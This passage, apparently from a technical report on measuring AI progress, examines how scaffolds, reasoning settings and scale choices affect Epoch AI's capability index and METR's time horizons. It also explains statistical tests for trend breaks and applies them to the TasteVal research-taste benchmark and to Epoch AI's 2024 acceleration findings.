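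With many benchmarks, the ability estimate absorbs an average of the gains. If the benchmark parameters stay fixed and the gains are small, the shift in a least-squares fit is roughly

shift in C = Σwg / Σw, where w = (αp(1 − p))²

Here the sums run over the model's benchmarks, and g is the scaffold's gain on each one. Benchmarks with steep slopes and scores near 50% count most. If a model has ten equally weighted scores and a scaffold adds 10 ECI points on three of them, its ability rises by 3 points. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so a 3-point rise equals about two and a half months of progress.

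This effect can also change the slope of the series. Older models have many scores on question-and-answer tests such as MMLU, where a scaffold matters little. The current list includes OSWorld 2.0, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and other tests that involve long tasks with tools. If newer models have more of their scores on such tests, scaffold gains make up a growing part of their measured ability.

Ho and colleagues excluded the many SWE-bench Verified entries that use specialised scaffolds, partly because few of those systems had results on other benchmarks. Where a model had several results under different settings, they used the highest, which favours models with many results. Epoch AI still does this across reasoning settings and hosting companies, to capture the upper end of what a model can do.

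Settings can have a large effect on scores. The earlier release listed them separately, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 an ECI of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a reasoning budget of 32,000 tokens. Its score on the OTIS test rose from 36% to 78%. For four other Claude models, extended reasoning added 1.6 to 3.9 ECI points, though with different budgets. The gain from reasoning is real and available to users, but a series that included reasoning for only some models would contain false jumps equal to several months of progress.

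The effect of a tool that helps with only one kind of work may be easier to see in a narrower index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* re-estimates each model's ability from its software or mathematics scores alone, keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes fixed. A coding tool should raise the software index relative to the general one. These indices can show such one-off jumps, but not differences in long-run growth, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

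### A possible scaffold term

One remedy would be to add the scaffold to the equation. This is a suggestion and not part of Epoch AI's method:

score = σ(α(C + G − D))

G is a scaffold's average gain, in the same units as ability, and is zero for a chosen reference scaffold. C would then be the model's ability with the reference scaffold, and C + G its ability with a scaffold whose gain is G. A forecaster could plot C or C + G, or track how the best available G rises over time.

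Estimating G requires knowing which scaffold produced each score, and many published results don't report it. It also requires running the same models on the same benchmarks in more than one scaffold. No fit can separate G from D if every benchmark has its own scaffold, or G from C if every developer's models run only in that developer's scaffold. Epoch AI would have to keep the lower scores it now discards when it takes the highest, and the excluded SWE-bench entries would become useful.

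A single G per scaffold would still be too simple, since the same software helps some models and hurts others. If the effect varies across models with a standard deviation of s, comparing two scaffolds on n models gives an average gain with a standard error of at least s/√n. With s at 3 ECI points, using nine models would reduce the standard error to 1 point at best, which is nearly a month of recent progress. Letting G grow with the model's release date could capture scaffolds that help newer models more. But the estimates would then use dates, so a later test for a break would partly depend on the growth in scaffold gains that the forecaster had assumed.

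### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point jump is equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. The objection, which applies even with perfect records of scaffolds, is that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A claim that progress is accelerating compares the sizes of steps, so it needs an interval scale, one on which equal differences stand for equal amounts. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, but the finishing order of a race is not, because the gap between first and second may be larger than the gap between second and third.

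If every ability C is relabelled as f(C), where f is any increasing function, the models keep their order. The predicted scores also stay the same, provided the equation converts each new label back to C before computing a score. But if C grows linearly and f is exponential, the relabelled abilities accelerate, so the same scores are compatible with both linear and accelerating growth.

The ECI rules out such relabelling by assuming that every benchmark has the same logistic curve, apart from its position and slope. There is no strong reason to expect chess puzzles, science questions and coding projects to share this shape, and the scores are too few and too noisy to confirm that they do.

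The choice of curve can make progress on a single benchmark appear to accelerate. Suppose scores rise from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% at six-month intervals. On a straight line, these are four equal steps. On a logistic curve, the last step is twice as large as the first, because the log-odds rise by 0.41 from 50% to 60% and by 0.81 from 80% to 90%.

Benchmark makers also respond to the models they test. More than half of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' lists date from 2024 or later, and many of these require several steps of reasoning. Models trained to reason appeared in the same period. Adding tests that suit the newest models gives more weight to their strengths in the index, which could produce part of the speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024.

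A wrong slope would have a similar effect. Suppose the fit gave ARC-AGI a slope of 0.16 when the true value was 0.21. A rise from 20% to 80% would then count as 17 points of progress instead of 13. If the fit underestimated the slopes of most newer benchmarks in this way, the series would steepen without any change in the pace of AI. METR's series could have a related fault, since the weakest models' horizons depend mostly on very short tasks and later models' horizons on longer projects. Both series might then appear to accelerate at about the same time because of how they were measured.

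### Replies and checks

One reply is that the ECI combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. At any time, some of them have leading models near the middle of the logistic curve, where it is almost straight, and these benchmarks have the most influence. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line between 0% and 100%. It fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. In another check, they left out random sets of benchmarks 100 times. The average growth rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54. Neither check settles whether growth sped up, because they didn't report rerunning their break test with the straight line, and the second check measured only average growth, not whether the rate changed over time.

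The objection is also weaker against a sudden break than against a gradual curve. Suppose ability C grows at rate b₁ just before date T and b₂ just after. On a smoothly relabelled scale f(C), the rates are f′(C)b₁ and f′(C)b₂, where f′(C) is the slope of f at the ability reached on date T. The ratio b₂/b₁ does not change, so a smooth relabelling cannot create or remove a sharp bend. However, it can produce gradual curvature, which a forecaster with few noisy points may mistake for a break. A scale that bends where one group of tests takes over from another can also produce a false break.

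A distortion in the scale occurs at a particular level of ability, while a change in the pace of AI development occurs at a particular date. One way to tell them apart is to compare leading models with a weaker group that reaches the same level later, such as models small enough to run on a laptop. If the weaker group's growth changes at the same level as the leading models' growth did, the scale is suspect. If both groups' growth changes on the same date, at different levels, a real change is more likely. The comparison can mislead if developers of small models adopted the new training methods later.

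Epoch AI or a forecaster could also refit the index in several ways:

- Use other curves, including asymmetric ones, and repeat the break test on each version.
- Estimate each model's ability only from benchmarks published before the model, since their makers could not have designed them around it.
- Let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before it and models released after it.
- Simulate steady progress with curves of varying shapes, and see how strange the shapes must be to produce the observed speed-up.

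The second check has a serious drawback, because many older benchmarks are saturated and can't separate new models. If the speed-up vanished under another reasonable curve, that would be strong evidence that it came from the scale. If it survived, the objection would still partly stand, because all the versions might share the same mistaken assumption.

A forecaster can avoid some of the problem by predicting concrete events, such as the date when a model will score 80% on a particular test. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether such a forecast comes true, but it still affects the forecast, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another.

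### The flat stretch in METR's scale

METR's scale has an outside unit, human time, so it is possible to check whether equal steps on it match equal steps in difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian did this with the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that a system's log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. They replaced that line with a flexible curve:

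log(p/(1 − p)) = a − βf(log t)

Here p is the chance of success, t the human time, a the system's ability and β a slope shared by all systems. The function f converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and it never decreases as human time increases. In a fuller version, each task has its own difficulty, scattered around the value that f predicts.

The fuller version also accounts for similarity between repeated runs of the same task. When a system attempted a task several times, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The standard model would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of six tasks.

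The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The objection about intervals mostly doesn't apply to this finding. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems, relabelling the difficulty scale can't change their order, and only an extreme relabelling could move them far apart.

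Nguyen and Fithian tested the curves by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Both versions had lower prediction error than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, all the methods gave nearly the same results.

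A flat stretch can make steady progress look like a jump. In a hypothetical case, ability rises by one unit every six months. Each unit corresponds to one doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where one unit covers the whole range. Horizons measured every six months would then be 1, 2, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. A forecaster would see a level shift of almost three doublings, with the same growth rate before and after, even though ability rose steadily throughout.

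METR's published horizons mostly don't show this jump, because the method forces a straight line through the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their fuller version and compared them with METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. The two matched with an R² of 0.996, which was closer than the match between Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons and METR's. METR's chart therefore works well as a plot of ability, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The published series is better for testing whether AI progress changed pace, while the corrected horizons are better for estimating when AI systems could do ten-minute tasks.

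Nguyen and Fithian's data end at tasks of about 30 hours, and f could be flat or steep again for longer tasks. METR's newer suite has much longer tasks, so forecasters need a separate comparison of human time and AI difficulty for that suite before they can tell whether a change in the doubling time measured on it reflects the models or the tasks.

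## Testing for a break with few data points

In a short series of time horizons or ECI scores, the last few points can rise faster than the rest by chance. A break test estimates how often random scatter around one unbroken line would produce a bend as large as the observed one. The test's starting hypothesis is that the level shift c and the slope change d are both zero in the break equation, y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + scatter. The forecaster rejects this hypothesis if such a large bend would rarely arise under it.

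### A date known in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date T in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to all the points and adds up the squared distances between the points and the line, which gives the residual sum of squares S₁. Fitting separate lines before and after T gives a second sum, S₂. The test statistic is

F = ((S₁ − S₂)/k) / (S₂/(n − 2k))

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters per segment, which is two for a straight line. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator is the scatter that remains around the two lines. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so some improvement is expected even without a break, and F is then usually close to 1.

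Suppose a series has 14 models, with S₁ = 1.8 for one line and S₂ = 0.9 for two, measured in squared doublings. Then F = (0.9/2)/(0.9/10) = 5.0. If there is no break, F with 2 and 10 degrees of freedom exceeds 4.10 only 5% of the time and 5.0 about 3% of the time. The forecaster would therefore reject the single line at the usual 5% level.

These percentages assume that the scatter is independent from model to model, roughly normal, and equally large before and after T. If the scatter differs between the two periods, Hansen's lecture *Structural Breaks* (2012) recommends a Wald test, which compares the two sets of coefficients using each period's uncertainty.

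The break date also has to come from outside the series, as with METR's change of evaluation software in January 2026. Choosing December 2025 because the chart seems to bend there would not meet this requirement. Finding a cause afterwards doesn't help, because AI companies release new tools so often that almost any month has a plausible one.

### A date found by searching

Richard Quandt, also in 1960, proposed computing the statistic at every possible break date and keeping the largest value. This value is called the sup-F, and its date is the estimated break date. The search leaves out dates near the ends, commonly the first and last 15% of the sample, because one of the segments would have too few points. With 14 models, this means at least three on each side of the break, which leaves nine candidate dates.

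The largest of nine F values is usually higher than an F at one date chosen in advance, so 4.10 is too low a threshold. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gave the first general theory for the correct threshold. The usual theory for comparing two models doesn't apply because the break date has no meaning if there is no break. In a correction with the same title, Andrews (2003) gives a 5% value of 11.72 for two parameters and 15% trimming. That value is for the Wald statistic, and dividing it by two gives 5.86 for F. The example's F of 5.0 is below this, so the break would be significant at a date chosen in advance but is not significant at a date found by searching.

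The 5.86 threshold still doesn't fit a capability series, because it was calculated for regressors without a trend. For such regressors, each tenth of the sample adds about a tenth of the information about the coefficients. That proportion doesn't hold for release dates, which keep increasing. Kurozumi (2014), in *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors*, calculated separate thresholds for a linear trend. With 5% trimming, the Wald threshold is 13.70 with a linear trend and 12.80 without a trend. The corresponding F thresholds are 6.85 and 6.40.

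| Situation | 5% threshold for F |
|---|---|
| Known date, 14 points | 4.10 |
| Searched date, large sample, no trend, 15% trimming | 5.86 |
| Searched date, large sample, no trend, 5% trimming | 6.40 |
| Searched date, large sample, linear trend, 5% trimming | 6.85 |
| Nine candidate dates, 14 points, worst case | 9.13 |

The last row divides the 5% error rate by nine, which keeps false alarms below 5% however the nine tests are related. It is too strict, because tests at neighbouring dates use nearly the same data. By the same reasoning, the p-value for F = 5.0 lies between 3% and 28%. The middle rows are probably too lenient, because they come from large-sample theory, which doesn't account for the uncertainty of estimating the scatter from ten degrees of freedom.

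A bootstrap gives a more precise answer:

1. Fit one line to the real series and keep the residuals, which are the distances between the points and the line.
2. Create an artificial series without a break by adding randomly drawn residuals to that line at the real release dates.
3. Search this series for a break in the same way as the real one, and record the largest F.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as high as the real one.

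The third step corrects for the search, which testing only the originally chosen date in each artificial series would not do. Using the real dates also accounts for the trend and the uneven gaps between releases. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025), a guide to these methods, recommends always using a bootstrap, even where published thresholds exist.

Using a bootstrap instead of large-sample theory can change the conclusion even with much more data. Hansen tested a forecasting equation for quarterly US economic output from 1960 to 2011, with seven coefficients that could change. The largest Wald statistic was 27, which gave a p-value of 0.008 from large-sample theory but 0.106 from a bootstrap.

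Estimating the date of a break is harder still. The best-fitting break in that equation was at the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed for small and moderate breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011. A forecaster who matches an estimated date to a product launch should check how many other launches fall inside the interval.

### Joined and disjoint segments

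The two lines in Chow's test are disjoint, so the series can jump at T as well as change slope. If the forecaster expects only a change of pace, the lines can be joined at T by setting c to zero:

y = a + bt + d(t − T)D + scatter

*A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) uses this form, with an unknown T, for ethane concentrations. For a given break date, joined lines add only one parameter, so if the series has no jump, the test is more likely to detect a change in slope.

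Suppose joined lines reduce the residual sum of squares in the example to 1.0, compared with 0.9 for disjoint lines. For a known date, the F statistic for a slope change is (1.8 − 1.0)/(1.0/11) = 8.8, above the 5% threshold of 4.84. The F statistic for adding a jump is (1.0 − 0.9)/(0.9/10) = 1.1, below its threshold of 4.96. These data would support a change of pace without a jump. The forecaster should choose between the two forms before testing, because trying both and reporting the stronger result is another kind of search.

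Joined lines would be the wrong choice for a new scaffold that lifts every model by the same amount. The jump would appear in the fit as a temporary change in slope, which could look like lasting acceleration when there are few later points.

Joined lines also make it easier to calculate an interval for the break date. According to *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System* (2018), the estimated date in a joined trend is normally distributed in large samples, which is rare among break problems. But a dozen models are not a large sample, so a bootstrap is safer here too.

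### More than one break

A series could speed up when a new tool arrives and slow down again once developers have used up the gains. A test for a single break can miss this, because one line through the whole series may fit almost as well as two. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that give the smallest residual sum of squares, subject to a minimum segment length.

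Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number of breaks up to a chosen limit. If this test rejects the hypothesis of no breaks, the forecaster can test one break against two, two against three, and so on. This sequence sometimes stops too early if it starts by testing zero breaks against one.

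A common shortcut is to find one break, split the series there and search each part for another. In many regressions, this eventually finds the right break dates, but Casini and Perron report Yang's finding that it can fail for breaks in a linear trend. A forecaster with a capability series should therefore estimate all the dates together.

With 14 models, two breaks and at least three models per segment, there are only 21 possible divisions, so a computer can try them all. But three separate lines use six parameters, and a line fitted to three points leaves only one degree of freedom. Unless the scatter is very small, a series this short can hardly support more than one break.

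### Watching new models arrive

Instead of searching an old series, a forecaster may want to know when new results have departed from the trend. Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) tests add up the errors in predicting each new point. *Retrospective change-point detection and estimation in multivariate linear models* (2011) lists two main versions. One, introduced by Brown, Durbin and Evans in 1975, uses recursive residuals:

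w = (y − ŷ)/√(1 + v)

Here y is the new model's value and ŷ is the prediction from a line fitted only to earlier models. The term v allows for that line's uncertainty at the new release date. The forecaster divides each w by the typical scatter and keeps a running total. If the trend continues, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. After a break, the errors tend to have the same sign, and the total eventually crosses a boundary. The other version, by Ploberger and Krämer, adds up the residuals from a single line fitted to the whole series.

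Suppose the old trend line is known exactly, models scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, and a new tool raises every later model by 0.3 doublings. The sum of the later models' deviations from the old line then grows by 0.3 doublings per model on average, while its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of models. The average sum is twice its standard deviation after four models and three times after nine. A permanent gain of 0.3 doublings could therefore take a year or more of releases to detect.

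In practice, a forecaster would keep refitting the line, which gradually absorbs the break and weakens the signal. Casini and Perron also warn that some CUSUM-type tests can become less likely to detect a break as it gets larger, because an unmodelled break inflates the estimate of the scatter. *Detecting multiple change points in linear models with heteroscedasticity* (Horváth, Rice and Zhao, 2025) offers a version adapted for data whose scatter changes, with an adjustment for small samples.

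Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If a forecaster ran 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Tests repeated after each new model share most of their data, so the chance is lower but still well above 5%.

Climate researchers have had this problem when testing whether global warming has accelerated. One team used data to 2023 and could not detect an acceleration, while another used data to 2024 and reported one with over 98% confidence. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) repeated the test as the record grew, at 432 monthly end dates. To set the detection threshold, the study simulated series with a constant warming rate and used the largest test statistic across all end dates in each series. With this threshold, acceleration became detectable between mid-2023 and mid-2024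 in three temperature datasets and was not yet detectable in the other two.

Vera-Valdés also proves that, given enough data, a break test will reject a single straight line and estimate a break date even when the trend is a smooth curve with no break. Before looking for an event at the estimated date, the forecaster should compare the two-line fit with a curve such as y = a + bt + qt², which has only one more parameter than a straight line.

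### A broken trend or a permanent random drift

The tests so far assume that each model's deviation from the line is temporary. In a random walk with drift, deviations are permanent:

new value = previous value + b × (time since the last release) + random shock

If one model is unusually good, the expected values of all its successors rise by the same amount. This is plausible for AI, since developers keep successful training methods. But if a model scores well because its evaluator happened to run it on favourable tasks, its successors gain no advantage.

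In 1989, Perron showed that a trend with an ignored break can be mistaken for a random walk. If a single line is fitted to a series whose level shifts, the line lies above the points for one long stretch and below them for another, so deviations from it seem to persist. The standard test then fails to reject the random walk, even though deviations from the correct broken line are temporary. When Perron allowed for breaks at the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973, most of the US economic series he examined looked like broken trends rather than random walks. Critics objected that he had treated these dates as known in advance when he had chosen them based on the data.

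Conversely, a break test designed for temporary scatter will find false breaks in a random walk, which drifts away from any straight line and often stays away. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) provides tests for both temporary scatter and random walks, with stricter thresholds for when it is unclear which applies. Later tests by Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu, and by David Harvey and colleagues, have almost the same error rate in both cases.

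These tests were designed for long series with regular observations. A forecaster with 14 unevenly spaced models can instead run the bootstrap twice, once with temporary scatter and once with permanent shocks whose variance grows with the time between releases. If the break is significant only with temporary scatter, the conclusion depends on an assumption that can't be checked with so few data points.

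### Why AI series are harder to test

Short series can reveal only large breaks. Suppose the 14 models in the example came out two months apart, with a possible slope change in the middle. With a scatter of 0.3 doublings, the standard error of the slope change is about 0.48 doublings a year. A test for a break at a known date would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 1.5 doublings a year, such as a fall in the doubling time from 6 to 3.4 months. It would often miss smaller changes, and detection is harder still if the date has to be searched for. Failing to find a break is therefore weak evidence that growth was steady.

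Keeping only record-setting models also distorts the scatter. A model with a lucky score is more likely to set a record, and later models that score slightly lower are then left out of the series. Testing more models also inflates the record. With random errors of standard deviation s, the best score among eight equally good models averages 1.42s too high, compared with 0.56s for the best of two. If s is 0.3 doublings, testing eight models per half-year instead of two would raise the record by about a quarter of a doubling without any progress. To allow for both effects, the forecaster can simulate all the tested models in each bootstrap series and then keep only the record-setters.

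Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so their deviations from the trend are correlated. If four models have deviations with a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as informative as that of 1.6 independent models. A test that treats the four as independent could therefore count one new model family as four pieces of evidence for a break. Drawing residuals by family would preserve the correlation, but most series contain too few families for that to work well.

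Uneven release dates make the result depend on a few models. When early releases are far apart and later ones are close together, the earliest models strongly influence the slope before the break. Trimming 15% of the models can also remove much more or less than 15% of the time period.

Forecasters care most about recent breaks, which are the hardest to test for. The search for a break date excludes the last few models, and Hansen notes that these tests have little power near the end of a sample. Andrews proposes an alternative that compares the deviations of the last few points with those of every earlier run of the same length. With 14 models, the last three can be compared with only nine such runs. Even without a break, the last three would deviate most about one time in ten, so the test can't reliably reach the 5% level.

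### TasteVal, a test for a break in research skill

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* applied a break test to a new capability series in October 2026. Their benchmark measures experimental research taste, which they define as skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. It has eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model.

The model under test describes the experiments and interprets the results. A second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, writes the code, runs it on one H100 graphics processor (GPU) and reports back. Keeping this system fixed separates research taste from coding ability. Each run is limited to 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours of clock time. Twenty-four human experts directed the same coding system under the same limits, with at least two experts per task. The best human attempt at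 each task is the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Since two runs rarely end with the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn compared them at the final score of the weaker run. They ran each model six times per task and took geometric means over runs and then over tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

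The researchers tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. They fitted the trend to 17 of these, excluding three they didn't consider frontier models at release (Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3). A model didn't have to set a record to count as frontier. GPT-5.4, for example, is in the trend with a multiplier of 0.21, although the earlier GPT-5.2 had reached 0.28. Including such models avoids much of the distortion that comes from keeping only record-setting ones.

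To find a break, they fitted separate lines to the logarithm of the multiplier before and after each release date that left at least three models on each side. The F-statistic was highest, at 26.5, on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months afterwards. Two lines explained 96% of the variation, compared with 82% for one line. When ECI scores replaced release dates on the horizontal axis, the F-statistic was again highest at GPT-5.2, at 14.5, so the multiplier also began to rise faster relative to general ability.

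The p-value accounts for the search over break dates. Jaffe and Sherburn used the residuals from the single-line fit to simulate 3,000 series without a break, then repeated the whole search on each one, which gave a p-value below 0.001. A rough check is consistent with this. For 17 models and a known date, an F of 26.5 has a p-value of about 0.00003 under the usual assumptions, and multiplying by the 12 possible dates gives about 0.0003.

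The bootstrap treats the residuals as independent, so it doesn't allow for related models or permanent shocks. The test also compares a two-line fit only with a single line, not with a smooth curve. The residuals from the single line were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, a pattern that gradual acceleration would also produce. The result is strong evidence against a constant growth rate, but weaker evidence of an abrupt change in December 2025.

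### How certain the new doubling time is

The 95% interval for the doubling time since the break is 1.7 to 5.0 months. It comes from 1,000 bootstrap samples that draw tasks at random and then runs within each task, with a new search for the break date in each sample. The break fell on GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and on GPT-5.4 in 20%. In most of the rest, it fell on Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.7. With the date fixed at 11 December, the interval narrows to 2.3 to 4.8 months. Most of the difference is at the lower end, because a later break date sometimes leaves a short, steep series of models after it.

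The earlier doubling time has an interval of 6.6 to 54 months, which doesn't overlap with the interval for the new doubling time. But both intervals hold the set of models fixed, so they reflect uncertainty from tasks and runs, not from which models happened to be released. In a separate check, dropping the two newest models lengthened the median doubling time only from 2.7 months in the main bootstrap to 3.0 months, and a significant break remained in 82% of the samples.

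Two disjoint lines can also include a jump in level between them. The multiplier rose 1.2 doublings, from 0.12 for Opus 4.5 to 0.28 for GPT-5.2, which was released a few weeks later. Part of the high F may therefore reflect a jump rather than faster growth. But when Jaffe and Sherburn joined the lines, the median doubling time after the break was still 2.5 months, so the faster growth doesn't depend on allowing a jump.

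### The reference chain and the scaffolds in TasteVal

The expert baseline can't measure very weak or very strong models well. All runs that end below the expert's first score get the same multiplier on that task. Once a model passes the expert's best score, only how fast it reached that score counts. TasteVal therefore uses GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0 as references, and compares each model with the reference closest to it in release date. It assigns the experts the release date of Opus 4.8.

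The researchers splice the results onto one scale using overlap models, which are models that can be measured against both of two neighbouring references. For each task, they divide an overlap model's result against the older reference by its result against the newer one. This ratio shows how much more efficient the newer reference is. They take the geometric mean of these ratios and multiply the means along the chain. This method assumes that the ratio is the same at every score. The ratio varies up to ninefold across tasks.

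An error in a join could create a false break, but neither join is at the right date to explain this one. The reference switches from GPT-4 to the experts towards the end of 2024, and to Opus 5.0 in mid-2026. An error in the second join could still affect the slope after the break. The median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months with different references or overlap models.

The scaffold also changes between models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o couldn't use tools reliably over long runs, so they ran in a simpler scaffold, where the model sees the task and earlier results and only proposes the next experiment. In preliminary tests, o1 and o3 did equally well in both scaffolds, but this doesn't establish how the simpler one affected the two weaker models. If it helped them, early growth would look too slow and the break too large. But the slow growth before December 2025 doesn't depend on those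 two models, because the published multipliers of the other four models before the break, from o1 to Opus 4.5, give a doubling time of roughly 13 months on their own.

Reasoning settings are a more likely source of a false jump. The researchers used the highest setting for each reasoning model except GPT-5.2. Most 2026 models ran at "max" or "xhigh", while the earlier ones ran at "high" or with a fixed thinking budget. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, so effort alone can more than double the result. The new settings could explain part of a level shift around the break, but they explain less of the growth among later models that all ran at their highest settings.

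### The same runs without an acceleration

Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated a performance multiplier, which compares final scores and ignores how much GPU time a model needed to reach them. A model that improves on a simple starting solution by half as much as the expert gets 0.5. This measure has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 (interval 8.4 to 29.8 months) and shows no significant break.

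| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Largest F, at December 2025 | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value if the date had been known | about 0.00003 | about 0.008 |
| p-value after the searched date | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months, then 3.0 | 14.6 months throughout |

The known-date p-values in the table come from the standard F distribution for 17 models. A forecaster who noticed the bend in the performance multiplier and then used Chow's test at December 2025 would have found a highly significant break. The break would have passed even the large-sample threshold of 6.85 for a searched date in a trending series. But it is not significant when compared with the results of repeating the search on simulated series.

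The absence of a significant break doesn't prove that final scores grew steadily, since a test on 17 models could easily miss a moderate acceleration. But the performance and compute multipliers can differ even if both are accurate. Extra GPU time usually brings less and less improvement, so a slightly better final score can correspond to a large saving in GPU time. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose 13%, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30.

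A forecast of how quickly AI systems could reach a given research result should use the compute multiplier and allow for faster growth. A forecast of how good their results will be after 40 GPU hours should use the performance multiplier, for which the evidence of a break is weak.

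## What break tests have found in AI series and what may explain the breaks

Researchers have run analyses like TasteVal's on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index Anthropic keeps of its own models. They report two accelerations, one in 2024 that appears in most series and one in late 2025 that is clearest for Anthropic's models.

### The acceleration of 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for a break in the ability scores of frontier models. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight segments and estimated the break date from the data. In April 2024, growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. They counted an acceleration as detected only if the ratio exceeded two, so this one narrowly missed the threshold.

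They also tested the rule by simulating benchmark scores for models whose progress suddenly sped up, then running the whole procedure on the scores alone. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long. The procedure detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations hardly any sooner than a doubling.

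The procedure also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by 1/0.38, or about 2.6. A forecaster who started at a 20% chance would therefore end at about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations rather than to confirm them.

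Epoch AI repeated the search on the ECI with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It fitted two lines that met at the break and tried 5,000 dates for the break. The best fit was at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Two information criteria, AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, both favoured the broken line over a single line. The difference in BIC corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are about six times as likely under the broken line, which is moderate evidence for a break. In 2,000 resampled datasets, the broken line had the better AIC 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80% of the time.

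The size and date of the break are less certain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two growth rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. In METR's horizons, measured on the older task suite, the acceleration was smaller, at 40%, and came in October 2024.

### Eight curves on four measures

Neither analysis compared the broken line with a smooth bend. Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* made that comparison with eight curves. In the table, y is the measure of ability and t is the time since the first model in the data.

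| Curve | Formula | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new slope |
| Broken line | One line or two, chosen by BIC | Changes at one date, if at all |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c log t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
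| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model writes code for unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools.

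Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to only the earliest models and measured how badly the curve predicted the models of the next six months. It then added one model to the fit and repeated the process until the data ran out. A curve that fits past data closely by following noise does poorly in this test.

The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate. The conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The single line predicted best on WeirdML V2.

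The reasoning split had an advantage because it used a label for each model, while the other seven curves used only dates. Its success also doesn't show what caused the break. Epoch AI points out that developers began using written-out reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation at run time within the same few months, and any of these would have favoured the same split.

### Anthropic's models since October 2025

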